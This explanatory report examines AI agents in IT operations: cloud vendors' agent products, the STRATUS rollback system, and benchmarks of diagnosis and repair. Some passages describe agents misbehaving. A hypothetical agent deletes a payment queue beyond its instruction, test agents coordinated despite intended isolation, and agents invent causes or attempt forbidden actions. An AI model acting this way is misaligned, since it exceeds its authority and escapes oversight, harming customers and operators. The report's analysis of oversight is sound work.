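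A separate identity does not help an agent that has lost track of what it has already done. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical hospital agent that orders supplies just before its connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent might order everything again when the connection returns. An operations agent could make the same mistake when adding servers or restarting a service. Giving each request a number that the receiving system recognizes would prevent many duplicates. The article also warns that if one identity service controls both the agent and the emergency override, a failure of that service could disable the override when people most need it.

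AWS announced AWS Ops Agent, a successor to DevOps Agent, at its re:Invent conference in December. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that the agent is generally available and can review changes before release and help resolve incidents. The report does not cover the agent's default permissions, so customers would be unwise to assume that it still cannot make changes by default.

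Two other AWS products relate more directly to oversight. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent an identity that others can verify. This should make it easier to tell which sub-agent acted. Greenlight, a preview service, turns plain-language instructions into rules, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Greenlight enforces those rules from outside the agent's environment. It resembles Google's gateway in that respect, but somebody still has to check that the rules match what the company meant.

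Agents from different vendors are also starting to work together. TMCnet's *New Relic Unveils Agent-to-Agent Integration with AWS DevOps Agent* (2026) announces that agents from New Relic, a monitoring company, can investigate incidents with Amazon's agent. This gives them more evidence, since New Relic's agents have data on the application and Amazon's has data on the infrastructure underneath. Working together may also make a wrong diagnosis harder to trace to one vendor.

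### Who answers for the change

The documentation for both products is much clearer about who may approve a change than about who is liable for a bad one. Microsoft limits approval to administrators, but its pages on run modes and permissions do not address liability. AWS records the operator's name, and the guide that Takayama quotes makes the customer responsible for limiting the role to the actions the agent is meant to take. Compensation for an outage would depend on the customer's contract with the cloud provider.

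In Autonomous mode, nobody approves individual changes. If the payment rollback went wrong, the last person to have made a relevant decision might be whoever created the response plan, perhaps months earlier, without noticing its default setting. Blame was also disputed after a December 2025 AWS outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

### Thoughtworks and "no-human operations"

The consultancy Thoughtworks has published an account of how its own operations practice handed work to agents over two years. Thoughtworks sells such services, and it advises readers to "build or buy" the kind of control software the account describes. The account divides the change into four stages.

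| Stage | What the AI does | What people do | Main risk, according to Thoughtworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from late 2024 | Suggests a reply to each ticket, based on procedures and past tickets | Handle every ticket and decide what to send | People need time to understand and adapt each reply |
| 2, from the third quarter of 2025 | Responds first to simple, low-risk requests | Review outputs and step in when the agent's confidence is low | Reviewers may approve without checking |
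| 3, from early 2026 | Plans a fix, writes and tests a code change, closes the ticket | Oversee the process and its results | Repeated model use gets expensive |
| 4, from early autumn 2026 | Sorts every request, then repairs the fault or passes it to a person | Observe or support the system, without routine work on tickets | The system may not recognize when it needs a person |

Thoughtworks surprisingly names cost as the main concern at the third stage, when agents had begun to plan and write fixes for less predictable faults. A wrong fix that passed its sandbox test seems at least as serious. Thoughtworks doesn't make clear whether a person had to approve each code change before it reached production.

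In September 2026, Thoughtworks replaced the large language models that sorted its requests with what it calls decision models. These smaller, specialized models are faster and cheaper because they assign each request to a category without writing open-ended text. Application alerts, change requests and users' questions now all go through the same steps. This simplifies the work, but it also means that a sorting error can affect many kinds of request. If the model learned to treat every slow payment service as a case for a restart, the restarts could hide an underlying memory leak for weeks while each ticket was closed as solved.

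Thoughtworks recognizes part of this problem when it says that risk moves from individual incidents to the "control plane", the layer of software that manages sorting, procedures, approvals and logs. People still set the limits, maintain the procedures and judge whether the system behaves as intended, so "no-human operations" is somewhat exaggerated. Thoughtworks also says that people can only observe this system, not work on it directly, which is hard to reconcile with its advice that operations leaders personally take charge of the controls. Thoughtworks doesn't report an error rate or how often the system escalates to a person.

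### Claims of speed

In Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026), AWS vice president Swami Sivasubramanian says that DevOps Agent gives teams "3–5x faster incident resolution". At that rate, an hour-long incident would take 12 to 20 minutes. The article gives no baseline or number of incidents, so customers can't tell whether AWS compared similar incidents or counted only those the agent handled well.

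In November 2025, the Microsoft blog post *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025) reported that the agent had saved the company's own product teams over 20,000 hours in total. By March 2026, Microsoft claimed savings of more than 20,000 hours every month, from over 1,300 agents that had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents. At 160 working hours a month, that equals the time of about 125 full-time engineers. Both claims could be true if use of the agent grew quickly. But hours saved depend on an estimate of how long people would have taken, and the count of mitigated incidents doesn't show how many mitigations the agent got wrong.

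NeuBird makes the most extreme claim. At re:Invent it launched a product that puts its agent in charge of an incident and calls in people when it needs their judgment. Stevens quotes NeuBird's president as saying that the agent can roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals, and that this used to take one large technology company a week. Since nobody can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, approval at that speed must mean a rule that the customer set in advance, which makes this bounded autonomous action.

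No one appears to have independently checked these speed claims. Takayama's test is outside evidence that AWS's approval controls worked on two demonstration faults, but it did not compare the agent's speed with an engineer's.

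## STRATUS, a team of agents that can undo its changes

Google's gateway and AWS's approval step are meant to stop a bad change before it reaches production. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that relies more on reversing bad changes afterwards. Its agents try a repair without asking anyone, and if it makes matters worse, they undo it and try another. This is bounded autonomous action. Zhao and colleagues found two systems with authority to change a service in their audit, and STRATUS is one of them. The researchers, from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, tested it on simulated failures, not in production.

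### Four agents and one writer at a time

STRATUS is a team of four agents that looks after services running on Kubernetes, a widely used platform that starts and restarts a service's programs and assigns them to machines.

| Agent | Job | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decides from telemetry whether something has failed | Read-only |
| Diagnosis | Finds the faulty component and tries to explain the fault | Read-only |
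| Mitigation | Plans a repair, breaks it into commands and runs them | Read and write |
| Undo | Reverses the commands of a failed repair | Write, to restore the earlier state |

An ordinary program, with no language model in it, determines which agent runs next. The detection agent passes its findings to the diagnosis agent, which passes its own to the mitigation agent. If the repair fails, the undo agent runs before the next attempt. Chen and colleagues rejected designs in which agents talk or debate until they agree, because operations work is urgent and the researchers wanted a fixed order they could reason about.

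In the payment incident, the mitigation agent might first start more copies of the payment service. If these used up all the database's connections and checkout got worse, the undo agent would remove the extra copies, and the mitigation agent could then try rolling back the release.

STRATUS also restricts individual commands. No agent may delete a namespace, which is a whole group of services, or string several commands together on one line. Where Kubernetes allows it, the mitigation agent can do a dry run first. Another rule bans commands that open an interactive session, because the agent cannot type into one and would wait forever. When STRATUS ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 10.5 percent of its commands would have hung without these restrictions.

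The undo agent works backwards through a list of recorded changes and reverses each one. Chen and colleagues concede that it is "arguably not intelligent", which seems a strength in a safety mechanism. They are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which changes to undo. This would be more flexible, but the model could choose wrongly.

### Transactional Non-Regression

Chen and colleagues call their safety property Transactional Non-Regression. In plain words, a failed repair attempt must not leave the system worse than it was. To make "worse" measurable, they give each state *s* of the system a severity score:

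μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent groups its commands into a transaction, a database term for a set of changes that either all stand or all get reversed. It records the state before the first command, *s*_pre, and checks the state after the last, *s*_post. The changes stand if the system is still up and the severity μ has not increased, meaning μ(*s*_post) ≤ μ(*s*_pre). Otherwise the undo agent restores *s*_pre. The property is that μ(*s*) ≤ *b* for every state *s* outside a transaction, where *b* is the severity when the detection agent found the failure.

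The proof starts with severity at *b*. Reading telemetry changes nothing, a transaction that is kept cannot raise the severity, and a reversed transaction returns the system to its state before the transaction. So no sequence of these steps can end with severity above *b*.

Severity is allowed to rise during a transaction because many good repairs temporarily make things worse. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the severity score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the change is kept. In another, the agent stops a service to patch it, which raises the score from 15 to 24. The faulty patch then raises it to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

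Customers would still have experienced the severity of 30. The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents read from it, but the payment service's memory would keep filling during the diagnosis, and severity could pass *b* without any action by the agents. So the property limits only the harm that agents add to an incident, and only if the score counts that harm. STRATUS would not undo a repair that cleared every alert but corrupted the evening's orders undetected.

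### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that only one agent writes at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that no transaction exceeds a fixed number of commands. Any of these assumptions could fail during a real company's normal operations.

STRATUS enforces the single writer with a lock that its own agents share, but engineers, release software and other vendors' agents can make changes without it. For example, the mitigation agent might record that the payment service has four copies and start a repair. If an engineer then sees orders piling up and raises the number to ten, and the repair fails, the undo agent restores the recorded four and the overload comes back. STRATUS may also undo a good repair if another team's faulty release raises new alerts during it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the property does not handle simultaneous writers. Google's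 gateway at least checks for other actions in progress.

Changes are easier to undo exactly on Kubernetes than on most older systems. Kubernetes keeps a description of how the system should look and continually adjusts the system to match, so restoring the earlier description reverses many changes. STRATUS converts some destructive commands that it cannot reverse into safer ones and rejects the rest. When an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to backup storage instead. But the Kubernetes description leaves out data inside the applications, so the old payment release might still be unable to read orders saved by the new one. Chen and colleagues name application data and interactions with outside systems as limits of their method.

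STRATUS limits each transaction to 20 commands. This bounds how long the agent holds the lock, but a single command can still cut the payment service off from its database. The researchers based the number on tests of how often the agent succeeded. When they raised its limit from three steps to ten, the GPT-4o version's success rate rose from zero to about 54 percent, and it gained little after 15. STRATUS also allows nine retries, so it could run up to 200 commands over ten attempts. To limit risk, a company would also have to limit the harm each command could do, for example by capping the number of customers it could affect.

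### Payments and orders that no rollback reverses

Suppose a repair restarts the program that pays the shop's suppliers. The program finds 40 payments without a confirmation and sends them again. The bank flags the duplicates, the severity score rises, and the undo agent restores the program's previous settings. Restoring the settings does not return the money. The shop can ask for it back, but that requires a new transaction, and a supplier may be slow to agree or may have spent the money.

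STRATUS's ban on irreversible commands might not prevent this, because a restart looks reversible. Kubernetes cannot detect the payments, which are a side effect inside the application.

Undoing changes can even make a repeated payment more likely. STRATUS rolls back the agent's state along with the system's, which helps the agent abandon a mistaken line of reasoning. In the hospital example in Eurasia Review, a staff member phones the supplier about the unconfirmed order and learns that the boxes are already on a truck. If someone then restored the agent to its state before the order, the agent would have no record of it and could order again.

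A record of actions in the outside world therefore has to survive any rollback. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, propose keeping such a record for AI-run communication networks. They are concerned with failures, such as a repeated external action or a half-applied change, that can leave a service looking healthy. Before retrying, the agent or a person could compare the record with the supplier's and check that the original spending approval still applies. Irreversible steps are also best left until the rest of a repair has passed its checks. The agent could prepare a payment run for a person to release.

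### What the benchmarks found

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that put faults into running test services and check whether an agent gets them working again. They compared it with each benchmark's reference agent and, on AIOpsLab, with two other agents. The table gives the share of mitigation problems that each agent solved.

| Benchmark | Model | STRATUS | Best other agent |
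|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab, 13 problems | GPT-4o | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| AIOpsLab, 13 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| AIOpsLab, 13 problems | Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| ITBench, 18 problems | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 9.2% |
| ITBench, 18 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 19.4% | No figure |
| ITBench, 18 problems | Llama 3.3 | 28.0% | 5.7% |

STRATUS led in every comparison, but the samples are small. Its 69.2 percent success rate means it solved nine of 13 problems, while the next best agent solved six. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 42 to 87 percent. The result also depended on temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied as it is raised. At the four higher temperatures tested, STRATUS solved between 33 and 56 percent of problems.

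STRATUS was also slower and more expensive. With GPT-4o, it took about 13 and a half minutes per AIOpsLab problem and cost 88 cents, while the benchmark's reference agent took under four minutes and cost 21 cents. On ITBench, STRATUS took almost half an hour. Most of the extra time was spent on retries.

The researchers then tested versions of STRATUS with parts removed. On AIOpsLab, a version limited to one repair attempt solved two of the 13 problems. A version that could retry but not undo solved three, because each new attempt started with the damage left by the previous one. STRATUS solved nine when it could both retry and undo. This is good evidence that retrying works much better from a clean start.

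STRATUS solved half the ITBench problems with or without undo. In eight of them, it had found that restarting the affected programs made the fault disappear, because the benchmark's fault injector did not recognize the restarted copies. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting. The ITBench score is therefore weaker evidence for STRATUS than it looks, and it is little evidence for or against undo.

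The results also do not show that a team was necessary. When limited to one attempt, STRATUS solved fewer AIOpsLab problems than the reference agent, so dividing the work among specialists cannot by itself explain its lead. The researchers did not test one agent working alone with the same tools, checks, retries and ability to undo changes.

The models in these tests are now old. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which several of STRATUS's creators co-wrote, tested STRATUS and two coding agents with newer models on a harder benchmark. The share of repairs that succeeded ranged from 40.4 to 78.5 percent, depending on the combination of agent and model. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody has measured the safety guarantee in production, where its assumptions would be harder to meet than in a test.

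### How one agent's mistake reaches the next

Chen and colleagues publish part of the log from a run in which a hotel-booking service had lost its storage settings, so its databases could not start. The diagnosis agent read the traces and passed on two possible causes, the search service and the website's front end, but both were only affected by the fault. The mitigation agent read the search service's logs and found nothing wrong. It then saw a refused connection in the front end's logs and began to suspect the network. A list of running programs showed six databases waiting to start, but the agent went on to check the network settings. In the benchmark results, STRATUS solved this problem after 152 steps and 14 minutes.

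A false alarm can be passed on in the same way, because the detection agent's alarm starts a process that ends with an agent changing the system. STRATUS with GPT-4o passed 29 of the 32 detection problems in AIOpsLab (90.6 percent), and the three it failed were the three in which nothing was wrong. An agent that always reported a fault would have got the same score.

If a repair takes five steps, each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and errors are independent, all five succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If a single misreading caused all the errors, the steps would fail together and the repair would succeed 95 percent of the time, but no agent would be able to notice the failures in the other 5 percent.

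Suppose a check after each step catches 80 percent of errors and never rejects good work, and the agent can redo a rejected step once, again with a 95 percent chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8 percent, and all five succeed about 94 percent of the time. If the check is another agent that reads the same mistaken summary and catches only one error in ten, all five succeed about 79 percent of the time, barely better than with no check.

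A useful check brings in evidence the agent did not already have. After a repair, STRATUS checks whether the alerts have cleared, the programs are healthy and users' requests succeed. In one test, every program appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 trial requests failed. The mitigation agent kept looking, found that a service was running the wrong program file and corrected it. All 120 requests in the next trial succeeded. A second agent that only read the first one's explanation could easily have missed the problem.

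### When a team beats one agent

Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that having separate agents lets them withhold write access from the ones that only investigate. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing services made of many small programs, goes further. One agent diagnoses the problem with read-only access and another proposes a repair. Ordinary software then tests the proposal against fixed rules before a third agent reviews it. The agents can choose from only seven kinds of action. The safety of a repair does not depend on any of the three agents being right, which is also the idea behind Google's gateway.

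Teams without such differences are less useful. In mABC, for example, agents work from the same supplied evidence and then vote on the cause of a failure. Zhao and colleagues conclude that voting reduces shared errors but does not remove them.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents and teams in 260 configurations with the same amount of computing. The results depended heavily on the task. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on structured financial reasoning, but a team whose members worked independently did 70 percent worse on planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked without checks, and by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work before combining it.

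*PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons from eight studies and found that teams scored on average about four percentage points lower than single agents that were given either several tries or a similar computing budget. It also recommends giving both sides the same checker, which the STRATUS comparison did not do.

Information theory gives a reason to expect this. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base their argument on the data processing inequality. Let *C* be the true cause of an incident, *X* the telemetry that one agent reads and *Y* the summary it passes on. Then *I*(*C*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*C*; *X*), where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The summary can lose information about the cause but cannot add any. In their experiments, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that take several steps of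 reasoning, given the same thinking budget.

The inequality applies only if the second agent has only the summary. An agent that can query the database's logs has new information and can therefore correct the first agent's mistake. Tran and Kiela also expect teams to match a single agent when that agent makes poor use of a long context, which is a real danger in an incident with gigabytes of logs.

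None of these comparisons was about repairing live services, so applying them to operations takes some guesswork. Investigation seems to suit a team, since one agent can read traces while another goes through recent releases. Repair is more like the planning tasks, because each command depends on what the last one did. STRATUS's rule of one writer at a time fits that pattern, although the rule was chosen for safety.

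### Who decided, when agents delegate

Delegation makes it harder to tell whose decision caused a bad change. Suppose the on-call engineer tells a coordinating agent to get checkout working again. A diagnosis agent reports that old messages are blocking the payment queue. The coordinator tells a mitigation agent to "clear the queue", meaning to process the messages. The mitigation agent deletes them instead, and 300 orders are lost.

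The system's log would show that the mitigation agent deleted the queue, which is true but not very helpful. The wording of the agent's instruction allowed the deletion, but the coordinator never ordered it and the engineer never mentioned a queue. Somebody had also given the agent permission to delete messages, perhaps months before. Zhao and colleagues say the organization remains responsible, and it is hard to see who else could be, since an agent cannot pay compensation or lose its job. The company still has to work out which person's decision to change.

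Separate agent identities, like those Google and AWS provide, show which agent acted but not who asked it to. The company needs a record of each handover to trace who made the request.

| What the record should hold | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| The person whose request began the work | The on-call engineer, "get checkout working again" |
| Who delegated to whom, and in what words | Coordinator to mitigation agent, "clear the queue" |
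| The permissions passed on, and when they expire | May change the payment queue for 15 minutes |
| The evidence passed on, with its source | The diagnosis agent's report and the queue's own figures |
| Any check or approval, and who gave it | None |
| The action taken and its result | Deleted the queue; 300 orders lost |

With this record, an investigator could see that the instruction was ambiguous, that the permission was too broad and that nobody had approved the deletion. Whoever configured the coordinator is responsible for the first problem, whoever set the permissions for the second, and whoever decided that deletions needed no approval for the third. The company could also enforce a rule that an agent cannot pass on more authority than it holds.

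Software outside the agents should write the record as the agents work, because an agent's later account of its reasons may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues want each operational result to come with a similar file, including the alternative explanations the agent considered and proof that the service recovered.

STRATUS makes this fairly easy because its agents hand over work in a fixed order. Teams whose agents can create helpers or message each other freely need much more careful records, and even those may be incomplete. In July 2026, test agents coordinated with one another even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. A company can rely on its record of delegation only if it also blocks, or at least monitors, the other ways its agents could communicate.

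## What tests show about agents on call

Few companies would let an unproven agent practise on a live service, so researchers test operations agents on a copy. AIOpsLab and ITBench, the two benchmarks Chen and colleagues used for STRATUS, work this way. Several newer benchmarks check more than whether the agent named the faulty part.

### How an operations benchmark works

The researchers start with a working application, often one of two demonstration programs: Online Boutique, a shop made of 11 small services, or Train Ticket, a booking site made of 41. They run the application on Kubernetes, simulate customer traffic and then break something, for example by giving one service the wrong port number for its database. The agent gets a short description of the symptom, such as failing payments, and tools for reading logs, settings and metrics. In some benchmarks it also gets tools for changing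 the system.

Scoring a diagnosis is fairly simple because the researchers know what they broke. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) compares the agent's answer with the faulty component and, where they apply, the fault's type and start time. Its strict score requires every part to match, and a softer one gives partial credit. Scoring a repair takes longer because someone has to check that the service has recovered and stays healthy.

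AIOpsLab, from 2025, was an early benchmark in which agents worked on live applications from detection to mitigation. ITBench, from the same year, added tasks in compliance and in controlling cloud costs. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in live tests the same fault can do more damage in one run than in another, depending on the traffic and on where Kubernetes places a program. Two agents may therefore score differently because they faced different incidents.

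OpenRCA avoids this problem by using over 68 gigabytes of recorded telemetry from 335 failures. The best agent in the original 2025 paper solved 11.34 percent of them. Zhao and colleagues still cite that paper as a sign that accuracy is low, but the models in it are old. The figure is hard to update because later systems were not all tested the same way. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), one of them trains on 60 percent of the benchmark, and the OpenRCA scores attributed to two others come from another team's attempt to reproduce them. The same paper describes a full run of OpenRCA with five models. The main kinds of failure appeared in both weaker and stronger models, and better prompts alone did not eliminate them.

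A successor, OpenRCA 2.0, has 500 cases and labels each step between the fault and the symptom. Zhao and colleagues report that agents named a correct service in 76.0 percent of cases, followed a verified path to it in 61.5 percent and found every root cause in 20.7 percent. The rise from 11 to 76 percent between the two benchmarks does not measure progress, because the cases and scoring differ. The gap between 76.0 and 20.7 percent within OpenRCA 2.0 is more informative, because it shows that agents often name a correct service without finding every root cause.

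### Right answers with missing evidence

Wang and colleagues wanted every agent to investigate the same incident and still choose its own queries. They injected each fault into a real Kubernetes system, confirmed that it had the intended effect, ran the diagnostic queries in advance and saved the results. An agent can then use 12 tools in any order and get the results recorded at the time. They dropped 46 of the 800 planned faults that produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms, leaving 754 cases of 57 types. Because the results are recordings, agents can diagnose these incidents but cannot repair them.

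The researchers also wrote down what an agent would have to see to confirm each cause. In one case, Online Boutique's currency service receives no traffic. Kubernetes sends requests to programs whose labels match a routing rule, and the rule demands two labels while the running program has only one of them. The evidence is complete when this formula is true:

*M*₁ ∧ [*M*₄ ∨ (*M*₂ ∧ *M*₃)]

*M*₁ is the fact that the service has no program to send traffic to, *M*₂ is the labels the rule requires, *M*₃ is the labels the program has, and *M*₄ is a configuration file that shows both sets of labels. Suppose an agent reads the rule and correctly reports a mismatch without checking the program's labels. It has established only *M*₁ and *M*₂. Partial credit averages the parts of each "and" and takes the best branch of each "or", so the agent scores (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75. Its completeness score is zero.

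Wang and colleagues tested 11 models in the same simple agent program, with at most 20 steps per case. A diagnosis counted as correct only if both the component and the type of fault were right. The average score was 0.59 on Online Boutique and 0.49 on Train Ticket. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, scored highest on Online Boutique (0.78) but scored 0.53 on Train Ticket, where GPT-5 came first with 0.68.

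These averages hide a large gap between easy and hard faults. On Train Ticket, GPT-5 solved 89 percent of the medium cases and none of the hard ones. In the hard cases, the researchers had overloaded a processor or disturbed the network, and every program could still look healthy. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on these cases, solving 29 percent. On-call engineers would also most like help with faults that slow a service without visibly breaking anything.

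GPT-5 often gave the right answer without the evidence for it. The table divides GPT-5's investigations into four groups. Wang and colleagues report the middle two rows, and the other two can be calculated from GPT-5's overall scores.

| GPT-5's investigations | Online Boutique | Train Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Right cause, complete evidence | about 35% | about 39% |
| Right cause, incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 29.4% |
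| Wrong cause, complete evidence | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Wrong cause, incomplete evidence | about 28% | about 30% |

Almost half of GPT-5's right answers on Online Boutique were therefore incomplete. Some may have been counted as incomplete only because the agent confirmed the cause in a way that the answer key didn't list. Wang and colleagues checked this by reading a random sample of 100 such investigations from GPT-5 and two other models. Only five had found a valid alternative. In 73, the agent stopped after seeing a telling error message, and in 22 it guessed between causes that the evidence did not distinguish.

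The software around the model also affects the results. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a limit of 50 tool calls. On Online Boutique, it found the right cause in 86 percent of cases and complete evidence in 83 percent. In the simple program with the same limit, it found the right cause in 81 percent and complete evidence in 68 percent. Codex processed more than twice as much text per case, so a company would pay more for the extra evidence.

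Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they showed three models successful investigations of past incidents with similar symptoms. The models' average accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on Online Boutique but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 on Train Ticket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so an old investigation may mislead the agent.

### How investigations go wrong

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, analysed 5,000 investigations step by step. They ran nine agent programs with the model Qwen3.5-Plus on 500 incidents in Train Ticket, then ran one of the programs again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each incident they also drew the route by which the fault had spread from service to service, and they compared it with the route that the agent reported:

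*F* = 2|*E* ∩ *E*\*| / (|*E*| + |*E*\*|)

*E* is the set of links the agent drew, and *E*\* is the set of true links. In the payment incident, the slowdown spreads from payment to checkout and from checkout to the website. An agent that drew links from payment to checkout and from payment directly to the website would score 0.5 because only one of its two links is right, even though it correctly named payment as the cause.

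ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent, named the right service in 79.2 percent of incidents with Qwen and 90.0 percent with Sonnet. But when it named the right service, its average score for explaining how the failure had spread was almost the same with both models, 0.66 and 0.67. With Qwen, all four general-purpose agents beat all five that researchers had designed for finding root causes. Lu and colleagues think the general agents did better because they were freer to change their approach as evidence came in.

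Lu and colleagues read all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's wrong diagnoses. Some agents skipped an obvious check, and others found the evidence but misread it. In 86 percent of the failures with Sonnet, the agent misunderstood what a measurement meant, for example by confusing the service that made a request with the one that received it. The agent took silence or missing data as a sign of health in 30 percent of the failures with Sonnet and 44 percent of those with Qwen, although a service that has stopped may write no logs.

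Failed investigations also tended to be longer. With Sonnet, ThinkDepth.ai took about 38 rounds of queries when it was wrong and about 31 when it was right. A company could reasonably call in an engineer when an investigation runs long. Many of the mistakes seem avoidable. When Lu and colleagues added checks aimed at them, accuracy on two other benchmarks rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent and model.

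Gong and colleagues built ORCA-bench in 2026 to test whether coding agents are ready for on-call diagnosis. In its 1,079 graded tasks, agents can read both telemetry and source code. Zhao and colleagues report that access to the code changed every measure of performance, and that agents invented causes in up to 40 percent of cases. That is a maximum, so a typical agent may invent causes much less often. Zhao and colleagues describe the test system as live, but according to Wang and colleagues the agents query a fixed six days of recorded telemetry. All the tasks come from one test system, and they measure how well agents diagnose faults but not whether they can fix them.

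### When an agent can act on its diagnosis

In one of Wang and colleagues' Train Ticket cases, the agent correctly reports that the login service is using the wrong port for its database. The port is set to 34001, and the agent confirms that nothing answers there. It never looks up the port the database does use, 3306, which is needed for the repair. An engineer who read this report would look up the right number before changing anything, but an agent with authority to change the setting would have to guess it.

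Diagnosing a fault without reading the code sometimes does no harm. In one case, the response time of a product catalogue rises from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the agent correctly blames a delay in the code without having read it. If a recent release had introduced the delay, a rollback would remove it even if nobody had read the code. But an overloaded processor can produce similar symptoms, and a rollback would then remove the new version while customers still faced slow responses.

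The GPT-5 results give a rough estimate of what a company would gain by requiring complete evidence before an agent acts. If GPT-5 acted on every diagnosis in the Online Boutique cases, it would act on the right cause 68 percent of the time. If it acted only when the evidence was complete, it would act in 39 percent of cases and be right in about 90 percent of those. An engineer would handle the other 61 percent. Under the same rule, Qwen3-14B, a small model, would be wrong in about two of every five cases in which it acted, because it often collected all the evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion.

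In a real incident nobody has the answer key, so an agent could not apply this rule as it stands. But a company could list the facts that an agent must establish before each kind of change. For example, before changing a database port, the agent would have to read the port from the database's own settings, and ordinary software could check that it had. That would complement a gateway like Google's, which checks whether a change is safe but not how well the evidence supports the diagnosis behind it.

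### Sixty faults in an hour

Most benchmarks give the agent one fault and a notice that something is wrong, and stop when it answers. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead puts agents in charge of a running application for about 90 minutes. About 60 faults arrive at an increasing rate during the first hour, so that around six are active at any time. Many come from code or configuration changes that looked harmless and passed basic checks. The agent isn't told about the faults and sees only a growing list of alerts.

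The benchmark runs the agent every two minutes, for up to 110 seconds each time. The agent has 19 tools, some for reading telemetry and code and others for taking actions such as restarts, rollbacks and patches. A safety gateway blocks forbidden changes, such as deleting the whole application.

The score follows each fault through three stages:

Score = 100 · (1 − *d*/2) · (1/*N*) · Σ (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

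For each of the *N* faults, *a* is 1 if the agent linked the fault's alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if it found the responsible service and the exact code or setting at fault, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is 0 otherwise. An agent gets no credit for a repair unless it has passed the earlier stages, and any attempt at a forbidden action (*d* = 1) halves the score. An agent that diagnosed every fault but repaired none would score 67.

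Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with two fairly cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three applications. The column on harm to users gives failed and slow requests as a percentage of those in a run where nobody intervened.

| Method | Model | Alerts linked | Cause found | Repaired | Harm to users | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
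| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 84.5% | 31.3 |
| Fixed script | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| ReAct, a simple agent loop | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 86.9% | 25.4 |
| RAG, one plan per turn | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% | 20.4 |
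| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 14.3 |

A script with no language model came second. It groups alerts by service and looks up the response, such as a rollback when errors rise, in a fixed table. It repaired the largest share of faults, though only 2.4 percent. The winner, Keep-agent, groups alerts by fixed rules and uses a model only for the diagnosis and the repair plan. Simple rules seem worth keeping, at least for sorting alerts under pressure.

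Agents often found the right service but failed to repair it. With Kimi K2.5, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted faulty services, but nobody ever repaired those faults. In one run, Claude Code needed to roll back a service with a bad version label. It first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the gateway rejected. It got to the rollback only two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, and the repair came too late.

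The time limit makes these results look worse than they might be in a company. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, while real faults don't usually have a time limit. Each method that repaired any faults had a median repair time of nearly seven minutes or longer. In shorter runs with faults that stayed until fixed, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired half of the faults when there were five and 18 percent when there were ten. Tian and colleagues warn that these runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference.

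In the column on harm to users, a difference of several points can arise by chance, because each comparison uses a single run without an agent. One method, ORBIT, never changed anything and still scored 92.8 percent with Kimi K2.5. RAG's 150.5 percent is harder to attribute to chance, and nearly half of its actions went to services with no active fault.

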